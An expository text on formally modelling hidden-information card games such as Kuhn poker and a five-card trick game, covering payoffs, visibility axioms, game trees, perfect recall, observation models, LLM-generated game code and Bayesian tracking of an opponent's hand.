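B's gain is A's gain with the opposite sign. Each of the six deals can be played in five ways, so the rules allow 6 × 5 = 30 different plays. Unlike the first player in Endriss's game, A can decline to bet without giving up her ante, and she may have to decide twice.

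Because A can have a second decision, B's position in the arena has to include the betting so far as well as his card. Suppose A passes, B bets and A passes again. The hand is over, but B has just seen a pass, as he did at the beginning, so if his position consists only of his card, his response allows him to bet again. Pavlovic's states have no place for public information other than the payoff matrices, so the modeller must either copy the betting into both private positions or add a public component.

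The payoffs depend on the betting only through each player's last move, which makes it possible to write them in a 2×2 table of A's gains:

| | B last passed | B last bet |
|---|---|---|
| **A last passed** | ±1 | −1 |
| **A last bet** | 1 | ±2 |

Two of the cells have no definite number because the result depends on the cards, as with a called bet in Endriss's game. Filling them with the average, zero, would make a 3 worth no more than a 1 at the showdown.

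### Two ways to score the showdown

One repair is to make the payoffs depend on the joint position as well as the moves. The pair of payoff matrices then becomes a function

u : P_A × P_B × M_A × M_B → ℝ × ℝ,

which gives the gains of A and B for every pair of private positions and every pair of moves. For Kuhn poker, M_A and M_B here stand for the players' last moves, and the modeller applies the function once, when the hand is over. Only the order of the two cards matters, so A's gains fit into two columns:

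| Last moves (A, B) | A has the higher card | B has the higher card |
|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 1 | −1 |
| pass, bet | −1 | −1 |
| bet, pass | 1 | 1 |
| bet, bet | 2 | −2 |

Both players know the whole table, but only a player with the 1 or the 3 knows which column applies.

Pavlovic's formula for the best response no longer works without further information. Suppose A opens with a bet and B holds the 2. If B passes, he loses one unit. If he calls, he wins two units from the 1 and loses two to the 3. Let *r* be the probability that A holds the 1. Calling gives B an average of 2*r* − 2(1 − *r*) = 4*r* − 2, which is better than −1 if *r* is greater than ¼. To make a sensible estimate of *r*, B has to consider how often A would bet with each card.

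The other repair keeps the payoffs indexed by moves and adds a final move that reveals the cards. If nobody has folded, each player must play "show 1", "show 2" or "show 3", and only the move that names his own card is legal. Comparing the two cards then works as in the trick game, but the pair "show 3, show 2" does not determine whether the winner gets one unit or two. The modeller could include the stake in the move, as in "show 3 for two units". Each player would then have eight moves (pass, bet and six ways to show a card), and only 14 of the 64 cells in the matrix would contain a payoff.

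Revealing the cards also changes what the players know. This does no harm in a single hand, because no decision follows, but over a series of hands A would learn from each showdown how B had played a particular card and could use that later. If the payoffs are indexed by positions instead, the modeller can decide separately whether the loser has to show his card. Indexing the payoffs is therefore the better general solution, and the only one if the cards affect the result but are never revealed. The revealing move is preferable only for keeping Pavlovic's matrices as he wrote them.

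Current definitions of games follow the first approach. Kovařík and colleagues define rewards that depend on the state of the world as well as the players' actions. Garrido-Merchán defines a game tree with payoffs at the ends, and each end has its own deal.

Thielscher also keeps payoffs and revelation separate. After the deal, Jane and Rick each go all-in or fold. If both go all-in, they see each other's cards and the higher card wins 100 points to 0. The cards stay hidden if only one goes all-in, which gives a result of 75 to 25, or if both fold, which gives 50 to 50. The printed rule for a score of 0 contains a mistake. It is supposed to compare two players' cards, but it uses the same letter for both cards and does not require the players to be different, so a single player can satisfy it. If Jane wins with the queen, the rules give her both 100 points and 0. Such mistakes are easy to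 overlook, so it is worth checking that every finished play gives each player exactly one payoff.

### Visible and invisible components

Private positions alone do not cover information that both players share, such as the betting, or that neither has, such as the identity of a face-down card. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, divide each position into as many components as the game requires. For players numbered 0 to *k*, the set of positions is

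POS = {0, …, *k*} × R₁ × … × R_r.

The first entry is the number of the player to move. Each other entry is a string of symbols, such as the name of a card. The relation *p* ⊢ *p*′ holds when a single move can turn position *p* into *p*′. A map called VISIBLE assigns each player the set of components they can see, and this set stays the same throughout the game.

Kuhn poker needs three components: A's card, B's card and the betting so far. A sees the first and third, and B sees the second and third. Suppose A holds the 2, B holds the 3 and A has passed. Then

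*p* = (B, 2, 3, "pass"),

with letters instead of numbers for the players. Reif and Peterson write vis_i(*p*) for what player *i* sees, including whether it is his turn, and invis_i(*p*) for the components he cannot see. In this example, B sees the 3, the pass and the fact that it is his turn. A sees the 2, the pass and the fact that it is not hers. A player notices somebody else's move only if it changes a component he can see or makes it his turn.

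The definition includes two axioms:

- **A1.** If it is player *i*'s turn at *p*, and *p* ⊢ *p*′, then invis_i(*p*) = invis_i(*p*′). A player cannot alter what he cannot see.
- **A2.** If it is player *i*'s turn at both *p* and *q*, at least one move is possible from each, and vis_i(*p*) = vis_i(*q*), then the sets {vis_i(*p*′) : *p* ⊢ *p*′} and {vis_i(*q*′) : *q* ⊢ *q*′} are equal. Positions that a player cannot tell apart offer him the same visible continuations.

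Under Axiom A1, a player cannot take a card from a face-down deck, because this would change a component he cannot see. A dealer who sees the deck has to make the move for him. Because the rights are fixed, a player who shows his card at the end of a hand cannot make its component visible, but he can copy the card into a public component.

Axiom A2 concerns results that depend on something hidden. Suppose that in Battleship, A fires at a square and "hit" or "miss" appears on the public board as part of her move. Before the shot, A can't tell a position with a ship on that square from one without. But the shot can only show "hit" in the first position and "miss" in the second, so the rule violates A2. The modeller can fix this by splitting the event into two moves. A names a square, which looks the same in either case, and then B, who sees his own fleet, gives the only answer the rules permit.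 Thielscher's referee in Kriegspiel serves the same purpose.

Pavlovic's responses satisfy both axioms automatically, as long as the modeller has written legality into them. A response depends only on the player's own state and the opponent's move, and changes only that state. The modeller has to be more careful when a single process updates all positions together, as in Pavlovic's 2009 version, because that process can access every player's cards.

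Reif and Peterson's definition has no chance moves and no numerical payoffs. A player loses when he cannot move on his turn, and the question is whether a team of players can force the other side to lose this way. A dealer added as an ordinary opponent could therefore choose the worst possible cards. To model a card game, one has to assign probabilities to the dealer's moves and payoffs to the final positions.

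### A game that breaks the second axiom

*On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* gives a small counterexample that shows what can go wrong without A2. The note is about the procedure in Reif's 1984 paper for deciding whether player 1 can be sure of winning a two-player game. Player 0 sees everything, and player 1 sees only part of each position. As in the 1981 definition, a player who cannot move loses.

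Player 0 starts by moving to one of two positions, "top" or "bottom". Both look the same to player 1, who sees only the symbol *c*. He has a single move in each of them:

- From "top", his move leads to a position that he sees as *c*₂. Player 0 cannot move there and loses.
- From "bottom", his move leads to a position that he sees as *c*₃. Player 0 has one more move there, after which player 1 cannot move and loses.

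Player 0 can simply choose "bottom" and win, so the correct answer is that player 1 cannot force a win.

Reif's algorithm keeps a set of all positions compatible with what player 1 has seen, and branches over what he may see next. When it is player 0's turn, every branch has to end in a win for player 1. When it is player 1's turn, one winning branch is enough. On this game the algorithm runs as follows:

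1. The set contains only the starting position, and it is player 0's turn. Both moves produce the view *c*, so there is one branch, and the set becomes {top, bottom}.
2. It is player 1's turn. The possible next views are *c*₂ and *c*₃, and one winning branch is enough. The algorithm tries *c*₂ and keeps only the position with that view.
3. It is player 0's turn, and he has no move. The algorithm reports that player 1 can force a win.

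The answer is wrong because step 2 treats the next view as player 1's choice. He has only one move, and whether he then sees *c*₂ or *c*₃ depends on what player 0 did earlier. The game violates A2 because "top" and "bottom" look the same to player 1 but have different visible continuations. When A2 holds, every view that can follow from one position in the set can follow from all of them, so choosing a view amounts to choosing a move.

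The note's author first concluded that Reif's algorithm was faulty, but a colleague pointed out that the example did not satisfy the definition of a game. As in Battleship, splitting the move solves the problem. Player 1's move now leads to the same view *g* from both positions, and player 0 then makes a forced move that reveals *c*₂ or *c*₃. The algorithm therefore branches over *c*₂ and *c*₃ on player 0's turn, where both branches must succeed. The *c*₃ branch fails, so the algorithm correctly reports that player 1 cannot force a win.

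### Checklist for a finished model

A complete model answers each question in the left-hand column, and the answers are common knowledge among the players:

| Question | Trick game | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves, and when? | Dealer, then A, B, A, B | Dealer, then A, B, and A again after a pass and a bet |
| Which deals are possible, and how likely are they? | 30, with probability 1/30 each | 6, with probability ⅙ each |
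| What does each player alone see? | Own hand | Own card |
| What do both players see? | Cards played so far | Betting so far |
| What does neither player see? | The face-down card | The card out of play |
| Which moves are legal? | Any card in the player's hand | Pass or bet, with any card |
| Does a move have the same visible results in positions the mover cannot tell apart? | Yes: the card moves from hand to table | Yes: the move joins the public betting |
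| When does play end? | When both hands are empty | After two passes, two bets, or a pass that follows a bet |
| What determines the payoffs? | The cards played to each trick | The last moves and, unless somebody folded, the order of the cards |

A program that follows the finished rules can test them quickly by counting the complete plays. Kuhn poker should have 30. The trick game should have 30 × 2 × 2 = 120, because A chooses between two leads, B chooses between two answers, and the second trick is forced. A higher count means the rules allow something illegal, such as playing the same card twice, and a lower count means one of them blocks a legal move.

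## Turning hidden positions into a game tree or an observation model

Once the rules are complete, the game tree follows from them, and a person or a program can draw it in four steps:

1. Put the deal at the root, with one branch for each possible deal, labelled with its probability.
2. At the end of every branch, look up who moves next and add a branch for each legal move. Note the new joint position and what each player observes. Continue until the rules end the game, and treat any later chance event like the deal.
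3. At every node where a player has to move, write down that player's record, which lists everything he has seen and done so far, in order. Nodes with the same record form an information set.
4. Write each player's total gain at every ending.

If two players move at the same time, one of them goes first in the tree and the other's record omits that move. If the available moves differ between two nodes in an information set, the player's record is missing something the player can see.

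In Kuhn poker, the root has six branches, one for each deal. The betting is the same after every deal, and there are four situations in which somebody has to decide:

| Betting so far | Player to move | Nodes | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | 6 | 3 |
| pass | B | 6 | 3 |
| bet | B | 6 | 3 |
| pass, bet | A | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **12** |

The tree has 55 nodes: the root, 24 decision nodes and 30 endings, five for each deal. Every information set contains two nodes, because a player who sees his own card knows that the opponent holds one of the other two. Garrido-Merchán also counts twelve information sets, but his diagram of A's first move shows three nodes in each of B's sets because it leaves out B's own card.

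Published counts of the same tree can differ. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) gives Kuhn poker 25 nodes and 30 endings, which matches the table if the deal counts as a node. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) lists 64 histories, while the four steps above produce 55 nodes. Anyone using such numbers to test a program needs to know what the author counted.

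The trick game has a larger tree. A first leads at 30 nodes, which form ten information sets of three, one for each hand she may hold. B answers at 60 nodes, which form 30 sets of two, because B sees his own hand and A's lead but not her other card. The second trick adds 120 nodes for A and 120 for B, with one legal move at each, and there are 120 endings. Including the root, the tree has 451 nodes, while the game has only 86 joint positions after the deal. The tree is larger because each node stands for a whole history, so the 120 endings are separate nodes even though both hands are empty at all of them.

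### What a player has to remember

In Pavlovic's trick game, a private position is just a hand, so grouping nodes by the player's current hand would be simpler than grouping them by his whole record, but it would make players forget some of what they had seen or done. A player who never forgets these things has *perfect recall*, which means that all nodes in each of his information sets share the same sequence of his own earlier information sets and moves.

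Suppose we add a rule to the trick game that lets B bet a point on winning the second trick before A leads to it. B has one card left, the 3. If A led the 4 to the first trick and B played the 5, A's last card must be the 1 or the 2, and B is certain to win. If A led the 1 and B played the 2, her last card must be the 4 or the 5, and he is certain to lose. A model that stores only B's hand puts both cases in the same information set, so B must bet with the same probability in each. That set contains 24 nodes, which perfect recall would split into twelve sets of two, one for each way the first trick could have gone.

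The position therefore has to include the cards already played, in order, and who played them. A heap of used cards is not enough for perfect recall, because it shows that the 4 and the 5 have gone but not which of them B played. His original hand doesn't need to be stored separately, since he can work it out from his remaining card and the one he played. With this extra memory, B's five one-card hands become 60 positions after the first trick. In Kuhn poker, the position has to include the betting so far. For other games, it is safest to store the player's whole record and shorten it only after checking that nothing important is lost.

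A forgetful player also has fewer ways to randomise. A player can choose a complete plan at random before the game (a *mixed strategy*) or randomise afresh at each information set (a *behavioural strategy*). Suppose a player must say "left" or "right" twice and wants to say "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half. If he remembers his first word, he can toss a coin once and repeat himself. If he has forgotten it, and even that he has already spoken, fresh coin tosses produce each of the four sequences a quarter of the time, and no other odds give the result he wants. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same results against any opponents.

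Poker programs and most other solvers use behavioural strategies, so they depend on this theorem. Schmid points out that without perfect recall, even finding the best reply to a known opponent becomes complicated, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. This does not contradict Nash's theorem, which allows players to randomise over complete plans. Kovařík and colleagues argue that the rules of a real game can't make people forget, so poor memory should be modelled as part of a particular player, not the game.

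### Recording observations instead of drawing a tree

The tree's information sets come from the players' records, but the finished tree does not contain the records themselves. Kovařík and colleagues propose keeping them in what they call a *factored-observation stochastic game*. "Stochastic" means that moves can have random results, and "factored" means that what a player observes has a public part and a private part. Besides the players, the model has five components:

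- **World states.** A world state contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, including all private positions and whose turn it is. One of the world states is the start.
- **Joint actions.** A joint action consists of one action for each player. Players who are not on turn make an empty action.
- **Transitions.** For each world state and legal joint action, the transition function gives the probabilities of the next world states.
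- **Rewards.** The reward function gives each player's gain from a joint action in a world state. Players try to maximise the sum of their rewards.
- **Observations.** Every transition produces a public observation for everybody and a private one for each player.

A modeller can translate a completed arena into this form directly. The private positions become part of the world state, the two players' moves form the joint action, the payoff function gives the rewards, and whatever a player sees of the opponent's move becomes an observation.

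In the following hand of Kuhn poker, A gets the 2 and B gets the 1. A bets and B passes:

| Joint action (A, B) | New world state | Public observation | A's private observation | B's private observation | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A has 2, B has 1, A to move | cards dealt | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (bet, empty) | A has 2, B has 1, A has bet, B to move | A bets | none | none | 0 |
| (empty, pass) | A has 2, B has 1, hand over | B passes | none | none | 1 |

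A's record at the end is "cards dealt, my card is the 2, I bet, A bets, B passes". Each record extends the previous one, so players automatically have perfect recall. The *public state* is the sequence of public observations alone, here "cards dealt, A bets, B passes".

Schmid describes these views as zooming in and out. After A's bet, the full description is "bet, 2, 1". A sees "bet, 2" and B sees "bet, 1", each of which is compatible with two deals. An onlooker who sees only "bet" has to consider all six deals. Kuhn poker has four public states in which a player must decide, each containing six of the tree's 24 decision points and three of its twelve information sets.

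### What the ordinary tree leaves out

An ordinary game tree has information sets only for the player who is about to move. Suppose B bets first in a card game where A has a face-down card. In one version of the rules, A looks at her card before B bets, and in the other she looks afterwards. In both versions, A knows her card by the time she acts, and B never sees it. The two versions therefore have the same tree and information sets, although A knows her card during B's turn only in the first.

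The tree also does not record which facts are public. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish public information from facts that everybody happens to know. For example, a traveller may know that a friend would gladly collect him from the airport, and the friend may know that the traveller would be pleased, but unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. Saying something aloud or laying a card face up makes it public, because everybody can see that everybody else has received the information.

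This missing information does not affect the game's equilibria, since the players have the same strategies and payoffs either way. It does affect methods that solve a large game in pieces, because the natural place to divide a game is at a public state. Designers of poker programs have usually added the public information by hand, using their knowledge of how the cards are dealt. Kovařík and colleagues show that it cannot always be reconstructed from the tree, because two games can have identical ordinary trees but different public information. They also apply an earlier reconstruction method to limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Along a history where one would expect twelve public states, the method finds only five, and these do not match the rounds of the game.

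The tree can keep this information if it has information sets for every player at every node and also groups nodes by public state. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every game in their form unrolls into such an *augmented* tree, and that every augmented tree with perfect recall comes from a game in their form, provided that players can always tell when a move has occurred. If we delete the additional groupings, we get exactly the ordinary trees that have perfect recall and are *timeable*. A tree is timeable if we can assign each node a time that increases along every branch and is the same for all nodes in an information set.

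Requiring a game to be timeable excludes some strange games. In one, a player may eat cookies for as long as he keeps rolling sixes, and his opponent cannot tell how many turns have passed. In another, the players' information sets require each of two events to come before the other. Games played at a table are timeable because the players experience time passing. If some branches have fewer steps than others, the modeller may have to add empty chance moves to make them match, but this makes the tree at most quadratically larger.

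### Allowing only public moves

Ordinary trees also represent simultaneous moves poorly. Li and colleagues draw two trees for Matching Pennies, one with each player moving first. In each tree, the first mover has perfect information and the other player has imperfect information, although both know equally little when they lay down their coins. Li and colleagues therefore study a simpler kind of game in which all ignorance comes from one draw at the start. Chance selects one of finitely many "worlds" with known probabilities, and each player can distinguish some worlds but not others. The players then move through a single *public tree*, where everybody sees every move. The payoffs depend on where they end up and on the selected world.

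Kuhn poker already has this form. Its six deals are the worlds, and its public tree has four decision nodes and five endings. A table of 30 payoffs for A, one for each combination of ending and deal, completes the description. This is much more compact than the 55-node tree and contains the same information, because the available actions do not depend on the cards.

For zero-sum games between two players or two teams, Li and colleagues study how hard it is to compute the *maxmin value*, the highest average gain that one side can guarantee. With one player on each side, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game if the players may randomise, but the problem is NP-complete if the player seeking the guarantee must follow a fixed plan. It is harder still for two teams whose members hold different information, such as partners in bridge. In every case they consider, games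 with only an initial draw and public moves are as hard in the worst case as extensive-form games in general, which may also have hidden moves and later chance events.

Some games are more awkward to write down because all worlds share the same tree, so the legal moves cannot depend on a player's cards. The trick game does not fit this restriction, since a player may only lead a card he holds. One remedy is to let players name any card but make the payoff for naming one they do not hold so bad that nobody would do it. Dice rolls during play can move to the initial draw if the rules fix their number and timing in advance, and this makes the tree only polynomially larger.

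Hidden moves need a more elaborate construction. Two partners each receive a secret digit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, then take turns publicly announcing 0 or 1. Each partner's *intended answer* is his announcement if his secret digit is 0, and the opposite if it is 1. The partners win if their intended answers agree. They can be sure of winning only if they settle on an answer beforehand and both disguise it with their secret digits. If they have settled on 1, for example, a partner whose secret digit is 1 announces 0. An opponent hears two random digits and learns nothing about the answer. If a partner ignored his secret digit and always announced 1, his intended answer would be random, and the other could not reliably match it.

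A public announcement can thus replace a hidden choice, but this requires another partner and more worlds. If the partners must be able to answer any of *q* questions, the number of worlds grows as *q*², and with *k* partners it grows as (2*q*)^*k*. The construction also covers only choices between two options, so it would not directly model a player who discards one of five cards face down.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can study games with public moves without loss of generality, but their results support this only for worst-case difficulty. When two problems are complete for the same class, a question about one can always be translated efficiently into a question about the other, but the translated game may look nothing like the original, and knowing its best strategy may be of little help in playing the original. Li and colleagues leave open how to turn an arbitrary game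 between two teams into one with public moves. For a card game with hidden discards, the tree and the observation model are therefore still the practical choices.

### The model as a program

Limit Texas hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ histories, according to Schmid, far too many to draw. A program can store the rules instead and generate nodes only when it needs them. Thielscher's language is one of several for writing such rules. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) proves that Ludii, a language for board and card games, can describe any finite extensive-form game with a tree that matches the original play by play. *Regular Games* (2025) introduces a language for turn-based games with hidden information and chance. Rules in this language form a graph with labelled edges, which a compiler turns into a fast C++ program.

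Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models to turn rules in ordinary English into game models. Deng and colleagues had three older OpenAI models write code to build complete trees for 18 games in Gambit, a standard program for game theory. The best model, GPT-4o, had five attempts at each of the eleven games with imperfect information. When asked for the whole tree at once, it produced a correct tree for only two of them, even with error messages to help it make corrections. When it worked out the information sets first and then built the tree, it succeeded at least once on all eleven. Its tree for Kuhn poker, the largest of the 18 games, was correct in two of five attempts.

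In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs instead of trees. Each program had to list the legal moves, carry out a move, assign probabilities to chance events, determine what each player sees, calculate rewards and recognise the end of the game. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote an *inference function*, which takes one player's observations and moves and returns a complete history, including hidden cards, that could have produced them. A standard search program then used this code to simulate 1,000 continuations before choosing each move.

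The language model received the rules and five sample games played at random. Lehrach and colleagues turned the sample games into automatic tests and returned any errors to the model for correction, up to 500 times. They used ten games, four of them newly invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. The five games with hidden information were Leduc poker (a larger relative of Kuhn poker), gin rummy, a bargaining game and two of the new games, Quadranto and Hand of war. The table shows how the programs did on new test games, and how the resulting player did in 100 matches from each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves:

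| Game | Moves and results correct | Hidden histories correct | Playing first | Playing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 8.9 points to 3.3 | 8.8 points to 4.7 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | −0.03 chips | +1.55 chips |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | +121 points | +123 points |
| Quadranto | 100% | 99% | won 91%, lost 8% | won 75%, lost 18% |
| Hand of war | 98% | 94% | won 35%, lost 56% | won 33%, lost 62% |

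Lehrach and colleagues report that their method matched or beat Gemini in all of the ten games except Hand of war. Some of these wins are weak evidence of the programs' quality. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited 99 of 100 games from one seat and all 100 from the other, by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce any move. Against the same search program with the correct rules, the machine-written player forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the programs were faulty because gin rummy's scoring has many stages. In Hand of war, 50 of the machine-written player's 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits, and it also lost more often than it won against an opponent who moved at random.

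In these experiments, the sample games showed the hidden cards, a setup Lehrach and colleagues call "open deck". In the "closed deck" version, the language model saw only what one player would have seen, so the tests could check only whether a proposed hidden history reproduced that player's observations. The share of correct hidden histories fell from 100% to 67% in bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy. In Hand of war, however, the programs played better than with the open deck, winning 54 games and losing 25 from the second seat. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the model could choose a simpler description of the game because it did not have to reproduce the hidden cards.

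Even a perfect score for hidden histories shows only that the proposed cards are possible. Suppose B holds the 2 in Kuhn poker and A bets. An inference function that always proposes the 1 for A would pass every test, because the 1 is consistent with what B has seen. But B would never consider that A might hold the 3, and so would call every bet.

Smaller models can also learn to write such programs. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 30 games. They automatically checked whether each program ran, then played 100 random games to look for contradictions, such as a finished game that still offered legal moves. They also compared the program with short example games and tested whether the hidden histories it proposed fit what a player had observed. The training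 made the model's programs more reliable, but games with imperfect information remained difficult.

### Errors that tests on random games miss

Most of these tests use randomly played games, and a program can pass them while getting an important rule wrong. In backgammon, the programs of Lehrach and colleagues passed 99.9% of the tests on new games but won only 15 of 200 games against the same search with the correct rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this problem in a small board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. The probability that it decides none of 40 random games is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. A player whose model lacked the rule scored 40% against an opponent with the correct model, compared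 with about 50% when both players had the correct model.

Aguilar Martín gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 incomplete rules and up to 54 real examples of the missing rule, but neither worked out the rule. In a further test, the error messages showed the correct result next to the wrong one, and all twelve programs still lacked the rule. When the written rules included the missing rule, the model implemented it correctly at the first attempt. With these models at least, completing the rules before writing the program was far more effective than correcting the program afterwards.

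Kuhn poker did not cause this problem. Both versions of GPT-5.4 wrote correct moves and a correct inference function, and play using their programs was exactly as good as play using the true rules. Aguilar Martín's inference functions have to return *all* hidden states that fit the observations, so a function that left out the 3 would fail. Kuhn poker is also so small that random games soon reach every information set.

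A program for a game with hidden information can get every move right and still be wrong about what each player sees. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board from the players. When the written rules didn't mention the hiding, the language model produced a program that passed every test of the moves but gave the players the correct view only 2% of the time. Counting the information sets would reveal this mistake, but counting the endings, as suggested earlier for Kuhn poker and the trick game, would not, because the mistake doesn't affect the moves.

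Mistakes about hidden states can also occur deep in the game, in positions that random play seldom reaches. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon and gave one player a deliberately faulty inference function. The function passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, but the player who relied on it lost every match. Replacing just one of the random games with a game played by a competent program exposed the fault.

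## Tracking what the opponent may hold

A finished model describes the observations a deal produces, but during play a player has to reason backwards from his observations to the hands the opponent may hold. A list of possible hands is sometimes enough, but usually he also needs to know how likely each hand is, which depends on how the opponent plays.

### Listing the possibilities

Suppose B holds {1, 5} in the trick game. A's two cards must come from the 2, 3 and 4, so she has {2, 3}, {2, 4} or {3, 4}. If she leads the 4, only {2, 4} and {3, 4} remain possible. B then knows that A's other card is the 2 or the 3, and that the one she doesn't hold is face down.

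The same reasoning works in any game:

1. Begin with every joint position that fits what the player sees after the deal.
2. When somebody moves, replace each position in the set with all the positions that one legal move could produce.
3. Remove the positions that would look different from what the player now sees, and go back to step 2 for the next move.

In the example, step 2 turns A's three possible hands into six combinations of a lead and a remaining card. Step 3 keeps the two in which the 4 is on the table.

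Reif's *powerset construction* turns these sets into a new game. Reif introduced the construction for two players in 1979, and he and Peterson extended it to teams. A position in the new game consists of what the player sees and the set of original positions that fit it. One move from such a set simulates every move possible from its members. The player can work out the set, so he has perfect information in the new game, and methods for games like chess apply to it. Reif and Peterson prove that the player can force a win in the new game exactly when he can force one in the original.

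The new game can be enormous, because *n* positions have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. The trick game's 30 deals have more than a billion such subsets, but only ten can arise for B, one for each hand he may hold. In the worst case, however, the exponential growth is unavoidable.

Teams are even harder to model because the modeller has to repeat the construction for each group of partners who share a restricted view, and each repetition adds another exponential. The method also works only if the partners can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Bridge partners cannot be ranked this way because they hold different hands. Without such a ranking, some games are undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether the team can force a win. Card games are decidable because they end after a limited number of moves, so a program could in principle try every strategy.

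Possibility sets are enough when one choice is best in every remaining case. For example, if B holds {3, 5} and A leads the 2, B should play the 3 and keep the 5 whether A's other card is the 1 or the 4.

They are not enough for the side bet from the previous section, in which B may bet a point on winning the second trick. Suppose B held {2, 4}, A led the 3 and B took the trick with the 4. B has the 2 left, and A has either the 1 or the 5. If A chose her lead by tossing a coin, the 1 and the 5 are equally likely and the bet is fair. If she always leads her higher card, she would have led the 5 from {3, 5}, so she must have the 1 and B should bet.

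*Inner-Learning* (2026), a paper on trick-taking games, first rules out impossible deals and then treats the card played as equally likely under all remaining deals. Here, its method would give the 1 and the 5 a probability of ½ each. That is a reasonable starting point against a stranger, but it ignores any evidence in A's choice of card.

### Adding probabilities

*Bayes' rule* takes that evidence into account. For each card the opponent may hold, it multiplies the card's probability before the move by the probability that she would make the move with that card. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

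Kuhn poker shows how this works. To keep card numbers apart from probabilities, we can call the 1, 2 and 3 the jack, queen and king, as Garrido-Merchán does. Suppose A opens with a bet three quarters of the time when she has the king, a quarter of the time when she has the jack, and never when she has the queen. These frequencies belong to one of the game's equilibria. An onlooker who knows them but sees no cards would reason as follows:

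| A's card | Before A moves | Chance of a bet | Product for a bet | After a bet | Product for a pass | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | ⅓ | ¼ | 1/12 | ¼ | ¼ | ⅜ |
| Queen | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ½ |
| King | ⅓ | ¾ | ¼ | ¾ | 1/12 | ⅛ |
| **Total** | 1 | | ⅓ | 1 | ⅔ | 1 |

The king is much more likely after a bet and unlikely after a pass. The totals also show that A bets in a third of all hands.

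B knows more than the onlooker because he can see his own card. If he holds the queen, A has the jack or the king, with probability ½ each before she moves. After a bet, the products are ½ × ¼ = ⅛ for the jack and ½ × ¾ = ⅜ for the king. Their sum is ½, so the jack has probability ¼ and the king ¾. After a pass, the products change places, and the jack has probability ¾. The same calculation for B's other cards gives:

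| B's card | A's card after a bet | A's card after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | king for certain | queen ⅘, king ⅕ |
| Queen | jack ¼, king ¾ | jack ¾, king ¼ |
| King | jack for certain | jack 3/7, queen 4/7 |

When B holds the queen and A bets, he should call if the probability that she has the jack is greater than ¼, as we saw when completing the rules. Here that probability is exactly ¼, so he loses one unit on average whether he calls or folds.

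### When the opponent plays differently

Even if B applies Bayes' rule correctly, his beliefs are only as accurate as his estimate of how often A bets with each card. Suppose he still expects her to bet with a quarter of her jacks, but she actually bets with half of them. When he holds the queen and she bets, the true probability that she has the jack is ⅖, so he loses 0.4 units on average by calling and 1 by folding. If she never bets with the jack, he loses 2 every time he calls, though the bet he sees is the same.

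If A bets with half her jacks, she bets in 5/12 of all hands instead of a third, and B might notice the difference over many hands. But the total alone doesn't show which cards the additional bets come from, so B would also have to see some of those cards at the showdown.

Bayes' rule gives no answer after a move that had probability zero. Suppose B expects A to pass with every card, as she does in another equilibrium of the game, but she bets. All three products are then zero, so the rule would require dividing zero by zero. If B holds the queen, he could justify calling by believing that A has the jack, or folding by believing that she has the king. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) point out in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* that the usual definitions of equilibrium for such games require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule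 only "whenever possible", and that some add further conditions for the other cases.

One remedy is to assume that players occasionally make mistakes. If A mistakenly bets one time in a thousand with a jack and three times in a thousand with a king, B should give the jack a probability of ¼. If the mistakes are equally common with both cards, B should give it ½. The probability depends on the ratio between two very small error rates, which B could hardly estimate from experience.

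A player can also use his private cards to recognise a departure from the strategy that an onlooker would miss. If A is supposed to bet only with the king, an onlooker who sees her bet will conclude that she has it. But if B holds the king, he knows that she has departed from the strategy.

Beliefs depend on strategies, and players choose their strategies based on their beliefs. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) traces this circular dependence to *signalling*, which occurs when a player's move reveals private information that matters to the others later. If the information no longer matters to anybody after the move, one can work out the beliefs before the strategies. In poker the information still matters, because the cards that influence the betting also decide the showdown.

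### Starting from the middle of a game

To analyse a chess endgame, one needs to know where the pieces are but not how the players chose their earlier moves. In poker, the earlier choices matter. Suppose A has bet in Kuhn poker, and we want to know how much she will gain on average from here. With the betting frequencies used above, four deals are possible:

| A's card | B's card | Probability | B's reply | A's gain |
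|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | ⅛ | fold | 1 |
| Jack | King | ⅛ | call | −2 |
| King | Jack | ⅜ | fold | 1 |
| King | Queen | ⅜ | fold | 1 |

A's average gain is ⅝, and it would be the same if B called with the queen. But if A bets only with the king, B should always fold, and A's average gain is 1. The public state, "A bets", is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine what the rest of the hand is worth.

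The *public belief state* supplies the missing information by combining the public state with the probabilities of each player's possible private situations. With these probabilities, the rest of the hand can be treated as a separate small game in which chance first picks one of the four deals and B then calls or folds. A program can therefore search a few moves ahead from the current public state and estimate what later public belief states are worth, without returning to the original deal.

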